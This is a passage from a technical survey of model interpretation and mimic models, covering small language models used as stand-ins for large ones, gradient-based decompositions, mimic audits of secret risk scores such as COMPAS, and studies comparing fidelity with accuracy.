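If the complex feature takes 5,000 more bits to describe and saves half a bit per example, the switch comes at 10,000 examples. Marty and colleagues tested the prediction on coloured digits, where colour was an easier but less reliable cue than the digit's shape. They estimated L from how quickly a network learns each feature, and shuffled one feature at a time to find which one the trained networks used. Across their experiments, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976, although real networks switched gradually.

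In another version of the task, even more data shifted the networks from relying on the digit's shape to relying on a set of watermarks that predicted the label only in the training environments. An analyst who fits a simple model to a small sample may therefore find a cue that a network trained on the full data no longer relies on, and miss one that the network learned from the additional data.

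### Small models as stand-ins for large ones

Developers of language models often use small networks to decide what data to train a large one on. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, tested whether a training set that helps a small model also helps a large one. They trained models of several sizes on each of ten training sets and recorded their losses, which are lower when a model gives more probability to the correct text.

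The losses of models with 57 million parameters generally tracked those of models with 760 million closely, though the larger models took 175 times as much computing power to train. This held even on HellaSwag and COPA, two multiple-choice tests on which the small models did no better than guessing. One likely reason is that accuracy depends only on which option the model ranks first. If better data raise the probability of the right answer from 5% to 15% while a wrong one stays at 40%, the model still chooses wrongly, but its loss falls.

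Models with 40 million parameters were poor guides on two question-answering tests, SQuAD and TriviaQA, and even the 57-million-parameter models were much less reliable on individual SQuAD questions than on HellaSwag. Each average correlation is based on only ten training sets.

Khaddaj and colleagues found similar results for images when they estimated which training pictures help or hurt a prediction. On ImageNet, estimates from networks a thousand times smaller predicted the largest network's behaviour almost as well as estimates from the largest network. The rank correlations were 0.19 for the smaller networks and 0.21 for the largest, so neither set of estimates was very accurate.

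A shared learning order may help explain why small language models work as stand-ins. In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tracked individual tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model predicts. The loss on a given token tended to drop suddenly and at a similar point in independent training runs. When the mix of training data changed, the order stayed broadly the same, but individual tokens changed position within it, especially late in training.

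These stand-ins are small but not simple, because nobody can understand a model by reading 57 million parameters. They let a developer run an experiment with less compute, for instance by removing a data source and retraining. If the small model gets worse, the large one probably will too, but the developer still won't know which feature either model relies on.

### A network as a sum of small updates

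Jeffares, Curth and van der Schaar (2024), in *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens*, simplify the training process instead of training a second model. A network's final output for an input x is its output before training plus all the changes that the training steps made to it. Their *telescoping model* replaces each change with a linear approximation:

f_T(x) ≈ f₀(x) + Σₜ ∇fₜ₋₁(x) · Δθₜ

Δθₜ is the change in the network's weights at step t, and the gradient ∇fₜ₋₁(x) measures how sensitive the output is to each weight just before that step. If raising one weight by 1 would raise a predicted house price by $300, and the step raises that weight by 0.01, the model adds $3. It does this for every weight at every step.

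An older approach takes the gradient once, at the start of training, and applies it to the whole change in the weights. Jeffares and colleagues compared this with updating the gradient at every step, using a small network that learned to tell handwritten 3s from 5s. Updating the gradient reduced the approximation error by orders of magnitude, and with small training steps the remaining error was negligible. However, the analyst must have access to the whole training run and compute gradients for every training and test example at each step, which probably takes too much computation for very large networks. The resulting sum is also far too long to read, so it is useful mainly for calculating other quantities.

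One of these comes from writing the same sum in terms of the training examples:

f_T(x) ≈ f₀(x) − Σₜ Σᵢ Kₜ(x, xᵢ) gᵢₜ

The term gᵢₜ is the change in the prediction for training example i that would reduce its error, and the kernel Kₜ(x, xᵢ) measures how much of that correction carries over to x. Gradient-boosted trees have the same form with a different kernel. When a new house falls into a leaf with 20 training houses, each of those 20 has a weight of 1/20 and all other training houses have a weight of zero. The two methods can still learn different things, because the kernel determines which training examples influence each prediction.

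The comparison may explain why boosted trees often beat neural networks on tabular data, particularly when some feature values are extreme. A tree's weights always lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, however unusual the input is. A network's kernel has no such limit, so an unusual input can produce far larger weights than any that occurred in training.

Jeffares and colleagues tested this on a housing dataset and several other tabular benchmarks. They ranked the test cases by distance from the centre of the data, then evaluated the network and the trees on test sets with more and more cases from the outermost tenth. As these cases were added, the network's errors grew faster than the trees' and its kernel weights became more extreme, while the trees' weights stayed stable. But the trees already had lower errors on the ordinary houses, so extreme inputs can explain why the gap widened but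 not why it existed.

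## COMPAS and other risk scores: mimic models of secret formulas

People who audit a commercial risk score usually can't retrain the model or alter its inputs to see how the outputs change, as researchers can with image networks, because the company keeps the formula secret. They may have only a list of people, a few facts about each, the scores those people received and what happened to them later.

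Tan and colleagues designed Distill-and-Compare for this situation. It subtracts the curves of an additive outcome model from those of an additive mimic. They tried it on four scores. For two, they knew which features the formula used, so they could check the method before applying it to COMPAS.

### Two scores with known inputs

New York police officers record their reasons for stopping people in the street. Other researchers had used these records to propose a formula for the risk that a stopped person has a weapon:

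S = 3 × suspicious object + 1 × sight or sound of criminal activity + 1 × bulge in clothing

Each term is 1 if the officer gave that reason and 0 otherwise. Tan and colleagues calculated the score for 126,457 records from 2012 and fitted a mimic to all 40 features in the data. The mimic gave the score's three features weights of 3, 1 and 1, and every other feature a weight of zero. This is about as easy as such a test can be, because the score is a sum, which an additive model can match exactly, and the data included all of the score's inputs.

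Tan and colleagues used the Chicago Police Department's risk score to test whether a mimic can reveal which features a formula uses. The score ran from 0 to 500 and estimated how likely a person was to be involved in a shooting, as victim or offender. The department released 16 features and said that the score used only eight, which did not include race or sex. The researchers fitted the mimic to all 16, and its curves were flat for the eight features that the department said it had not used. The outcome model's curves for those eight were not flat, so the features did help predict shootings, and a lack of signal in the data can't explain the mimic's flat curves.

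In both tests, the auditors had every feature the formula used. If Chicago had withheld one, the mimic could have used a correlated feature in its place, and the curve for a feature the score never used might have sloped up or down. This is the main problem with auditing COMPAS.

### Comparing the curves

An outcome model measures risk in log-odds, while a score can have any units, so subtracting one curve from the other makes sense only if equal steps in the score correspond to equal steps in log-odds. This was not the case in Chicago, where outcomes hardly varied among people who scored below 350 and risk rose sharply above that. Tan and colleagues suggest that the score's designers may have stretched the part of the scale that mattered most to them, or that the score was developed on different data.

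To fix this, Tan and colleagues fitted a rising curve that converts each score into the log-odds of the outcome, then trained the mimic on the converted scores. For example, if 10% of people who scored 300 and 50% of people who scored 400 were later involved in a shooting, the converted scores would be −2.2 and 0. They call this conversion calibration, and the Lending Club score needed it too. COMPAS and the stop-and-frisk score already had a straight-line relationship with log-odds, so they didn't need it.

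Calibration also hides some faults. If a company's highest scores exaggerate everyone's risk, calibration corrects them before the comparison, so the auditor can still see whether the score overrates one kind of person relative to another, but not whether it overrates people in general.

After calibration, a positive difference (mimic minus outcome model) means that the score assigns more risk than the outcomes warrant. To see how much of the difference could be noise, Tan and colleagues split the data in many ways, refitted both models each time and measured how much the curves varied. The 95% confidence interval is

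difference ± 1.96 × √(Var(mimic) + Var(outcome) − 2 × Cov(mimic, outcome))

The two curves covary because both models learn from the same people. An unusual group of 60-year-olds in the sample may push both curves in the same direction, and subtracting one curve from the other removes that shared shift. If each curve has a variance of 0.04 and their covariance is 0.03, the interval is ±0.28, compared with ±0.55 if the covariance were zero. Each interval applies to a single point, such as age 50. An auditor who checks dozens of points should expect a few to look significant by chance, although Tan and colleagues' estimates tend to make the intervals too wide.

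Tan and colleagues also compared pair terms in models of loans issued between 2007 and 2011 through Lending Club, an online lender that rates the loans it arranges. In the outcome model, having a mortgage raised the risk of default more for loans from 2007 and 2008, around the subprime crisis, than for later ones. The mimic model's term for the same two features covered a much narrower range. Lending Club may have been slow to update its ratings as conditions changed, but the comparison can't confirm that.

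### A test for missing features

Suppose a score uses employment, which also predicts the outcome, but the auditor's data omit it. For an unemployed person, the mimic will tend to predict too low a score and the outcome model too low a risk, so the two models will make large errors on the same people. Tan and colleagues therefore test for missing features by measuring the correlation between the sizes of the two models' errors.

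The 95% confidence interval for this correlation was 0.10 to 0.13 for COMPAS, while the intervals for the other three scores all lay between 0 and 0.03. The COMPAS correlation is weak but clearly above zero, so the data probably lack something that the score uses.

The test can only find missing features that both affect the score and predict the outcome. If a formula includes a question that doesn't predict the outcome, omitting it from the data will increase the mimic's errors but not the outcome model's. The two models' errors could also be correlated because, for instance, both do badly on types of people who are rare in the data.

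The mimics' fidelity is stronger evidence. Tan and colleagues fitted several kinds of model to each score and measured the root mean squared error (RMSE), roughly the size of a typical error in points.

| Score | Scale | Linear formula | Additive model | Additive model with pairs | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop-and-frisk | 0–5 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Chicago Police | 0–500 | 17.4 | 17.2 | 16.5 | 14.0 |
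| Lending Club | 2–36 | 3.27 | 2.60 | 2.52 | 2.48 |
| COMPAS | 1–10 | 2.11 | 2.01 | 2.00 | 2.02 |

More flexible models reproduced the Chicago and Lending Club scores more accurately. With COMPAS, every kind of model had an RMSE of about 2 points, enough to turn a low score of 4 into a medium score of 6. If all ten scores were equally common, that error would correspond to an R² of about 0.5.

Tan and colleagues found 3,000 more people who had COMPAS scores but no recorded outcomes, and adding them to the mimic model's training data reduced the error only from 2.0 to 1.98. Training on 1,000 people raised the error only to 2.1. Since neither a more flexible model nor a larger sample made much difference, missing features are the most likely reason for the poor fit.

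### ProPublica's regression

COMPAS, sold by Northpointe (now Equivant), is a set of scores that estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. It is still in use, and *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center* (2026) evaluates it at a jail in New Mexico. Most outside analyses use data from Broward County, Florida, where the news organization ProPublica obtained the scores of people assessed in 2013 and 2014 and matched them to criminal records.

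ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016) describes a logistic regression that predicts whether a defendant received a medium or high score (5 or more) instead of a low one. The regression is a mimic model fitted to data on 6,172 people, using their race, sex, age group, number of prior offences, the seriousness of the charge and whether they reoffended within two years. Reoffending is an odd feature for a mimic model, since a score can't depend on something that hasn't happened yet. ProPublica included it to adjust for the higher reoffending rate among Black defendants.

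Being Black had a weight of 0.477, which multiplies the odds of a medium or high score by 1.61. ProPublica reported this as Black defendants being 45% more likely than white defendants to receive a higher score. The 45% applies to the regression's baseline case, a man aged 25 to 45 who faces a felony charge, has no prior offences and doesn't reoffend. His predicted chance of a medium or high score is 17.9% if he is white and 25.9% if he is Black. For the separate score that predicts violent crime, the equivalent of the 45% figure was 77%.

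Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, argue that the race effect may come from the way ProPublica coded age. ProPublica's regression sorts people into three age groups (under 25, 25 to 45 and over 45) and treats everyone in a group as the same age. Their 2018 version wrongly said that ProPublica had assumed a straight-line relationship with age. The 2020 version corrects this, but either way of coding age can produce a race effect that isn't in the score.

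### How a badly shaped age term creates a group effect

A score that depends only on age might be 4 at age 20 and 2 at ages 40 and 60. The people aged 20 and 60 are in group A, and the person aged 40 is in group B. An analyst who doesn't know the formula fits a straight line for age plus a term for group A, and gets 4 − 0.05 × age, plus 1 for people in group A.

| Age | Group | Real score | 4 − 0.05 × age | Group term | Fitted score |
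|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | A | 4 | 3 | +1 | 4 |
| 40 | B | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 60 | A | 2 | 1 | +1 | 2 |

The fitted formula matches every score, so its fidelity is perfect, but it adds a point for belonging to group A, and the real score doesn't use group at all. The real score falls with age and then levels off, which a straight line can't do. Because group A holds the youngest and oldest people, the group term can make up for the line's errors. Comparing the groups' average ages would not have revealed the problem, since both are 40.

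A line that falls until age 40 and then stays flat would also fit these three people's scores perfectly, with no group term. Their scores can't show which formula is right, but the score of a 20-year-old in group B could. That person's real score is 4, while the straight-line formula gives 3.

Broad age groups can cause the same error. In the Broward data, according to Rudin and colleagues, the median age at assessment was 27 for Black defendants and 33 for white defendants. Both ages fall in ProPublica's middle group. On the age curve that Rudin and colleagues fitted to COMPAS, a 27-year-old scores about 0.34 points higher than a 33-year-old on the raw scale, from which Northpointe derives the scores of 1 to 10. If Black defendants within the middle group are also younger on average, the regression will attribute some of the effect of age to race. (Age groups can change a SHAP explanation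 too, as a later section shows.)

Age also complicates ProPublica's better-known finding, which doesn't depend on a regression. Among defendants who did not reoffend, 45% of Black and 23% of white defendants had medium or high scores. *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, a reply published the same year, concluded that ProPublica had used faulty statistics and not shown that COMPAS was biased. Rudin and colleagues tried a rule that predicts rearrest for everyone aged 24 or under. Its false-positive rate was also higher for Black defendants, by about 10%, though the gap for COMPAS was larger.

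### What the additive mimic found

Tan and colleagues let the effect of age take any shape in their mimic, which avoids the problem with broad age groups. They compared the mimic with an outcome model trained on the same Broward data.

The mimic and outcome models largely agreed on the effects of prior offences and of age between 20 and 70. They differed over age 70, but only 0.5% of people in the data were that old. At ages 18 and 19, the mimic predicted low risk, while the outcome model predicted the highest risk of any age. Tan and colleagues found that the effect of being very young depended strongly on other features, such as sex and the seriousness of the charge. They suggest that if COMPAS can't represent such combinations, it may compensate by giving the youngest defendants lower scores overall. This explanation is speculative, and only 3% of people in the data were between 18 and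 20.

The mimic also assigned Black defendants more risk, and white defendants less, than the outcomes warranted. This race effect remained when the age curve was flexible, so broad age groups can't fully explain it. But the mimic lacked many of COMPAS's inputs, and if any of them are correlated with race, its race term will pick up some of their effect.

The outcome model is trained on recorded outcomes, which Tan and colleagues note may have been biased by past discrimination. In *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited*, Barenstein (2019) also found an important error in the files ProPublica built to study reoffending within two years. Mistakes in these outcomes can distort the outcome model and one of the features in ProPublica's regression, but they don't change the COMPAS scores that the mimic reproduces.

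The finding on gender has better support. The mimic assigned women more risk than their outcomes warranted, and men less. ProPublica's figures, which don't rely on a model of the score, show the same pattern. Among people rated high-risk, 47.5% of women reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of men. If a high score meant the same for both sexes, these rates should be similar. Northpointe offers a separate test for women, but Broward County did not use it.

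### The lower edge of the scores

Rudin and colleagues object that no regression on ProPublica's features can show how COMPAS uses age or race, because the data lack too many of COMPAS's inputs. Suppose younger defendants are more often unemployed, and COMPAS adds points for unemployment. If the data don't include employment, those points will appear as an effect of age, even in a flexible mimic model.

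Northpointe's guide for practitioners gives the general form of the formula but not the weights. Each score subtracts points for the defendant's current age and age at first arrest and adds points for several subscales based on a questionnaire. The violent score uses subscales for history of violence, breaking the terms of past supervision or release, and education and work. The general score uses criminal involvement, substance abuse, and education and work. The full questionnaire has 137 items, but Equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* (2018) points out that most assess defendants' needs and are not used in the risk scores. Rudin and colleagues could reconstruct only 11 of the 26 items behind the violent score's subscales and 4 of the 26 behind the general score's, and they had no data on education, work or substance abuse.

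They solved this by looking at the lowest scores instead of the average ones. COMPAS is a computer program, so its scores should contain no random noise, and every subscale can only add points. The lowest score at any age should therefore belong to someone with no prior arrests whose subscales add nothing, so that person's score depends only on age. If the data include at least one such person at most ages, the lower edge of a plot of scores against age will trace the age part of the formula, however many other inputs are missing.

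According to the guide's equation, this edge should be a straight line. Rudin and colleagues found that it bent. After removing fewer than ten people whose recorded ages looked wrong, they fitted a line with two bends to the raw general scores of 100 people with no known criminal record:

- up to about age 33: −0.056 × age − 0.181
- from 33 to 50: −0.033 × age − 0.961
- from 50: −0.021 × age − 1.534

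At age 30, the lowest possible score is about −1.86. If a 30-year-old scores −1, the 0.86 points above that minimum must come from the subscales, a younger age at first arrest, or both. The violent score curves more sharply with age, falling by 0.205 points a year up to about age 22 and by 0.026 a year after 48.

Rudin and colleagues subtracted the age line from every defendant's score, then used criminal history and age, with and without race, to try to predict the remainder. The table shows the RMSE on the raw scale.

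| Model | General, without race | General, with race | Violent, without race | Violent, with race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear formula | 0.573 | 0.562 | 0.472 | 0.464 |
| Random forest | 0.533 | 0.524 | 0.460 | 0.447 |
| Boosted trees | 0.521 | 0.506 | 0.452 | 0.443 |
| Support vector machine | 0.524 | 0.514 | 0.462 | 0.447 |

Since race made little difference, Rudin and colleagues concluded that COMPAS depends on race at most weakly once age and criminal history are taken into account. They found a large race effect when they repeated ProPublica's regression, but they argue that an accurate mimic that uses race doesn't prove that COMPAS uses it if a mimic without race is almost as accurate.

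Adding race lowered the errors only slightly, by 2% to 3%, but it did so in all eight comparisons. A small change in overall error can reflect a noticeable difference between groups. If the drop in error for boosted trees on the general score, from 0.521 to 0.506, came from a constant gap between two groups of equal size, that gap would be about 0.25 points, as much as the score falls over four years of a defendant's twenties. The results are therefore consistent with a modest difference in scores between Black and white defendants of the same age and criminal record. Any such difference could come from the missing items on education, work and substance abuse, and would not mean that the formula uses race directly.

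### Doubts about the age line

The lower edge shows the age term only if the data include people with the lowest possible subscale scores at nearly every age. Rudin and colleagues could check this for criminal history but not for education, work or drugs. If hardly any 19-year-olds have the qualifications and steady work needed for a low score on the education and work subscale, the edge will be too high at 19, and a linear age term will look curved.

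The age line also differs from the curve in Tan and colleagues' mimic for the youngest defendants. The line is highest at 18, where the mimic's curve was low. Both could be accurate if 18- and 19-year-olds tend to get few points from subscales missing from the data, because their low totals would then be attributed to age in the mimic. In that case, the mimic would describe the scores that young people receive, and only the line would show how the formula uses age.

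Criminal history was also a surprisingly poor predictor of the rest of the score. Rudin and colleagues give several possible reasons, including errors in the court records, differences in how they and the county counted offences, and scores calculated from the wrong inputs. One defendant with 22 arrests and 40 charges had a violent score of 1, the lowest possible. If some scores contain such mistakes, no mimic of the formula will reproduce them.

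Two Northpointe employees, Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza, replied to the paper, and Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) quote and answer their main points in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*. Jackson and Mendoza wrote that the guide describes the violent score only informally, and that "discussions of appropriate variable transformations are beyond its scope." Rudin and colleagues answered that the guide prints an equation, which practitioners and reporters would naturally take literally. They also took the reply as a sign that Northpointe transforms age nonlinearly, as they had conjectured. That seems likely, though Jackson and Mendoza don't mention age in that passage or confirm the line that Rudin and colleagues fitted.

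Rudin and colleagues tried to show that the line captured all of the effect of age by predicting the rest of the score with and without current age. They found almost no difference. Northpointe also objected to this check, because both versions included age at first arrest, which a model can use to recover some of the information about current age. Rudin and colleagues replied that they had looked for an effect of age at first arrest and found none. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because a model can use a feature to infer current age even if the COMPAS formula gives that feature no weight.

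Northpointe's third point was that COMPAS counts arrests, whereas Rudin and colleagues had counted charges, and one arrest can lead to several charges. When they recounted by arrest, the lower edge of the remaining general score, plotted against criminal involvement, became somewhat clearer. Their earlier finding that COMPAS depends only weakly on criminal history may partly reflect how they counted offences. They now think that cleaner records might reveal this part of the formula too.

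According to Rudin and colleagues, Northpointe also said that COMPAS is a logistic regression with a small number of transformed features. If so, it is a simple model that is a black box only because it is secret. Northpointe was trying to patent the model, which would make the formula public. Anyone could then change one entry in a defendant's record and recalculate the score.

### How much could a good mimic rely on race?

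ProPublica's mimic depends on race, and Rudin and colleagues found mimics that do almost as well without it. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, propose a way to find the limits of such disagreement. Instead of interpreting one mimic, they find the least and the most that any good mimic in a chosen class could rely on a set of features. They measure a model's reliance as

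reliance = error after scrambling the features ÷ ordinary error

A reliance of 1 means that scrambling the features doesn't change the error, and 1.5 means that it raises the error by half. In the first section, reliance varied widely among four FICO loan models with similar accuracy. Fisher and colleagues calculate the range of reliance across an entire Rashomon set. They can't list every model in the set, so they search for the two extremes by minimizing different weighted combinations of the errors on the ordinary and scrambled data.

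They applied this to the COMPAS violent recidivism scores of 3,373 Black and white defendants in Broward County. Each mimic predicts a defendant's score from how closely the defendant resembles each of 500 others, so it can represent nonlinear effects and interactions between features. The Rashomon set included every mimic whose squared error was within about 10% of a reference model's.

| Features scrambled together | Reference model | Range across good mimics | 95% confidence interval for the range |
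|---|---|---|---|
| Race and sex | 1.09 | 1.00 to 1.56 | 1.00 to 1.73 |
| Age, prior offences and felony charge | 2.78 | 1.77 to 3.61 | 1.62 to 3.96 |

At least one good mimic doesn't use race or sex, though scrambling these features could raise the error of others by as much as 56%. However, every good mimic relies heavily on age, prior offences and the felony charge. Scrambling those features raises the error of any good mimic by at least 77%, which is more than scrambling race and sex does for any of them.

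The range also shows the limits of Rudin and colleagues' method, which compares errors with and without a feature. When Fisher and colleagues retrained their model without race and sex, its error fell by 6%, so a model can mimic COMPAS well without them. But other mimics that are about as accurate do use them, and COMPAS could resemble either kind.

To apply the range to COMPAS itself, Fisher and colleagues have to assume that at least one mimic in their class relies on race and sex as much as COMPAS relies on them or their unmeasured proxies. Nobody can check this assumption without the formula. They also treat prior offences as a legitimate feature, although unequal arrest rates can make a criminal record partly a proxy for race. A score could therefore rely little on race by this measure and still disadvantage Black defendants through their records.

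The upper limit of 1.56 is for race and sex together, so it doesn't show how much a mimic could rely on race alone. Sex may account for a good part of that limit. In ProPublica's regression for the violent score, being female lowered the log-odds of a medium or high score by 0.729, while being Black raised them by 0.659.

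## Insurance costs, house prices and benchmark suites: fidelity compared with accuracy

Nobody outside Northpointe can check a mimic of COMPAS against the real formula. But when a network is trained on public data, an analyst has the inputs, the real outcomes and the network's output for every case, and can test whether a mimic that matches the network also captures what makes the network accurate. In *Faithful to What?*, Jackson Eshbaugh tests this for the simplest kind of mimic, a linear formula.

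Eshbaugh trains a network f to predict a number, finds the linear formula g that best fits the network's outputs, and calls the R² between the two the *linearity score*:

λ(f) = 1 − E[(f(x) − g(x))²] / Var(f(x))

E is the average over all cases. As a check, Eshbaugh trained a network on the curve y = x sin(x) for x between −4 and 4, with added noise. The network had an R² of 0.98 on the outcomes and a linearity score of −0.01. The linearity score should be near zero because the curve has the same shape on both sides of x = 0, so the best straight line through it is flat.

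### Medical insurance costs

On a public dataset of medical insurance costs, the linear mimic had a fidelity of 0.92 but predicted costs less accurately than a linear regression trained directly on them.

| Model | R² on real costs |
|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.87 |
| Plain linear regression | 0.78 |
| Linear mimic of the network | 0.67 |

Eshbaugh concludes that a model trained to mimic a network can closely match its predictions and still miss the structure in the data that makes the network accurate.

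Call the real costs y and the plain regression ℓ. If the analyst fits ℓ and g by least squares to the same cases, the difference between them is also a linear formula. It is the best linear fit to y − f, the network's own error. Least squares also guarantees that no linear formula can predict what is left of y after subtracting ℓ, so the two sources of error simply add up:

E[(y − g)²] = E[(y − ℓ)²] + E[(ℓ − g)²]

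The last term is the squared size of the linear part of the network's error, so a linear mimic can never be more accurate than plain regression on these cases. The two are equally accurate if the network's error has no linear part.

The mimic's error is 0.33 of the variance in costs and the regression's is 0.22, so the last term must be 0.11. The network's total error is 0.13 of the variance. If all the figures describe the same cases, a linear correction would remove most of that error and raise the network's R² from 0.87 to 0.98. Rounding could change the 0.11 by at most 0.01.

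An R² of 0.98 would be very surprising for medical costs, and a network with two hidden layers should have easily learned a linear correction by itself. Either Eshbaugh's network was poorly fitted or the figures come from different samples. The x sin(x) test somewhat supports the second explanation. A least-squares formula with a constant term can't have a negative R² on the cases used to fit it, so the −0.01 must come from other cases. If Eshbaugh also scored the insurance models on separate cases, the equation holds only approximately, and a small test set could account for part of the gap.

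A mimic can still have high fidelity without capturing what makes the network more accurate than plain regression. Suppose a network reached an R² of 0.87 and its remaining error were pure noise, unrelated to the inputs. Its linear mimic would have an R² of 0.78 on the real costs, the same as plain regression, and a fidelity of 0.78 / 0.87, or 0.90. The mimic would reproduce 90% of the variation in the network's outputs, but the network's advantage over regression would lie entirely in the other 10%. However, Eshbaugh's finding that the mimic did much worse than plain regression is probably due to this particular network or the way it was tested.

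### House prices outside the training range

Eshbaugh's second real dataset contains house prices in California. Eshbaugh trained the network and its linear mimic only on homes in the middle 80% of the income range, then tested both on similar homes and on homes in the lowest and highest tenths.

| Test homes | Fidelity | Network's RMSE | Mimic's RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle 80% by income | about 0.65 | 0.519 | 0.718 |
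| Lowest 10% | 0.289 | 0.548 | 0.676 |
| Highest 10% | about 0.65 | 0.927 | 0.841 |

Fidelity was nearly the same for the middle and highest incomes, but the network was more accurate in the middle and the mimic was more accurate at the top. An analyst therefore can't use fidelity to decide which of the two models to trust on unfamiliar cases, and this result doesn't depend on the equation above. The low-income row is less clear, because fidelity fell by more than half while the mimic's accuracy was closer to the network's than in the middle range. If the network gave most of these homes similar prices, even small disagreements between the models would produce a low R².

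Lin, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World*, work out when a linear model will do better than a flexible one in a new setting. They assume that the linear part of the relationship stays the same and that only the nonlinear part changes, from g_s in the training setting to g_t in the new one. The linear model has the lower squared error if

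E[g_s g_t] / E[g_s²] < 1/2

The linear model is more accurate if the nonlinear pattern carries over to a new setting at less than half its original strength. Suppose a flexible model has learned that an unusual combination of features adds $20,000 to a home's price. If the combination adds only $8,000 in the new setting, the flexible model is wrong by $12,000 and a linear model that ignores the combination is wrong by $8,000. If it adds $12,000, the errors are reversed. A flexible model usually also has more estimation error from limited data, which makes the linear model more accurate in more cases.

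This may partly explain the result for the expensive homes, but the proof also assumes the inputs have the same distribution in both settings, and Eshbaugh deliberately changed the incomes. The network may just have extrapolated badly. Lin and colleagues also point out that a spurious pattern can be linear, and then the linear model will learn it too. They recommend testing on whole hospitals, regions or time periods the model has never seen, because a random split of the original data can't show that a pattern fails elsewhere.

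### How much accuracy do simple models give up?

The insurance network explained 9 percentage points more of the variance in costs than plain regression did. Judging whether that gap is typical requires many datasets. The Penn Machine Learning Benchmark, a public collection of tabular data, includes 90 yes-or-no prediction tasks. On 69% of them, the best complex model had a higher F1 score than the best simple one. F1 combines the share of predicted positives that are correct with the share of actual positives that the model identifies. The simple models were trees, rule lists and linear formulas with at most seven parts. The complex ones were random forests, support vector machines, small neural networks and very large versions of the simple models.

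The gap was small on most datasets and very large on a few. On some, the simple models were clearly better. The gap tended to be wider when a straight boundary separated the classes poorly, and narrower when more of the data was noise.

Small mimics of the best complex model had slightly higher F1 scores, on average, than small models trained directly on the outcomes. The advantage came from the datasets where the complex model was already better. Least squares rules out such a gain for linear formulas, but an algorithm that grows a tree one split at a time can miss the best tree. A complex model may give the algorithm cleaner targets by smoothing over odd cases. TREPAN's tree similarly beat C4.5's on the heart data. However, the mimics could take five forms and the directly trained models only three, and the comparison used the form from each group that scored best on the test set. The best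 of five will tend to score higher than the best of three even if the mimics are no better, so the true benefit may be smaller than it looks.

Simple models also differ a good deal among themselves. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 readable methods on 216 real datasets from the same collection. On the 137 datasets with numerical outcomes, explainable boosting machines ranked first. Symbolic regression, which searches for a short mathematical formula that fits the data, was close behind, with no statistically significant difference in score. Next came additive models with curves fitted by small neural networks, and linear formulas with added squares and products. Ordinary linear models and decision trees limited to a depth of six were near the bottom.

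The ranking depended on the data in fairly predictable ways:

- Symbolic regression did best when the relationship was strongly nonlinear or there were few cases. It lost ground on larger datasets, probably because the software prefers short formulas even when there is enough data to support longer ones.
- Linear models fell behind on nonlinear data but coped well with many features.
- When a single feature closely tracked the outcome, all the methods did about equally well.

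To test the methods under distribution shift, Billa and colleagues trained them without a quarter of the outcome range, such as the highest values, and tested them on that quarter. The boosting machines, symbolic regression and neural additive models still ranked highest. Decision trees and the formulas with squares and products fell in the ranking, while linear models with a penalty on large weights held up better.

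The methods had no such order on the 79 yes-or-no datasets. The boosting machines did slightly better than the others and naive Bayes, which treats the features as independent within each class, did badly, but the remaining methods' results overlapped. Billa and colleagues trained a random forest to predict, from a dataset's properties, how far one method would outperform another. It worked for numerical outcomes but rarely did better than a constant guess for yes-or-no ones, so an analyst with a classification problem has little choice but to try several methods.

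Billa and colleagues compared readable methods only with each other, so their ranking doesn't show how far a boosting machine trails ordinary boosted trees or the newer networks pretrained on many tables. The 69% figure doesn't show this either, because it comes from a comparison with no additive models among the simple models and no boosted trees among the complex ones. Adding current methods could raise or lower it.

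### Summarizing a random forest

A random forest averages the predictions of hundreds of decision trees, each grown on a different random sample of the data. Each tree is readable in principle, so an analyst can build a summary from the trees as well as from the forest's outputs. In *Interpreting Random Forests*, Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues (2026) compared 12 ways of building such summaries on 11 simulations and 67 real datasets. They measured how closely each summary matched the forest's predictions and, separately, the forest's use of variables.

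SLIM, a mimic that divides the cases with a small tree and fits a linear formula in each leaf, matched the predictions most closely on 23 of the 28 datasets with numerical outcomes. A single linear formula was among the top three on 14, and Mairhöfer and colleagues recommend using it when it does about as well as SLIM, since one set of weights is easier to read than several. They also understate SLIM's complexity, because they counted its splits but not the weights in its leaves.

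On the 39 classification datasets, inTrees matched the forest best on average. It collects rules from the forest's trees and keeps a short ordered list of them, chosen by how well they predict the real outcomes rather than how well they imitate the forest.

The summaries that matched the forest's predictions often used different variables from the forest. In one simulation, only eight of 100 features affected the outcome. The forest's most typical tree, the one with the smallest average distance to all the others, was the summary closest to the forest in its use of variables, but it matched the forest's predictions worse than any other summary. It had 671 splits and used all 92 irrelevant features. Node harvest, a weighted average of overlapping rules, typically found seven of the eight relevant features and used none of the irrelevant ones.

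Which summary is better depends on the question. Node harvest gives a better account of the process that generated the data. But the trees in the forest split on irrelevant features, and an analyst could not learn from node harvest's cleaner summary whether noise in those features could change the forest's predictions.

Mairhöfer and colleagues mostly report average ranks, which don't show how large the differences between methods are. Some methods also failed on many datasets. Node harvest, for example, produced results for only 13 of the 28 numerical datasets, so its good performance may not extend to the rest.

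### Coefficients that change with the sample

People often read a linear mimic by its signs and weights, for example to say that a model's price estimates rise with income. In *φ-Table*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) tested whether such statements still hold when the sample changes. They trained random forests on seven datasets, used SHAP to choose the most important features, and fitted a linear formula to the forest's outputs. They then resampled the cases 50 times, refitted the formula and measured how far the weights moved relative to their original size. The table shows averages over 20 random splits of each dataset.

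| Dataset | Fidelity | Average change in weights |
|---|---|---|
| Power plant output | 0.976 | 1% |
| Air quality | 0.957 | 7% |
| Building energy use | 0.928 | 12% |
| California house prices | 0.777 | 65% |
| Airfoil noise | 0.625 | 8% |
| Concrete strength | 0.596 | 12% |
| Bike rentals | 0.400 | 13% |

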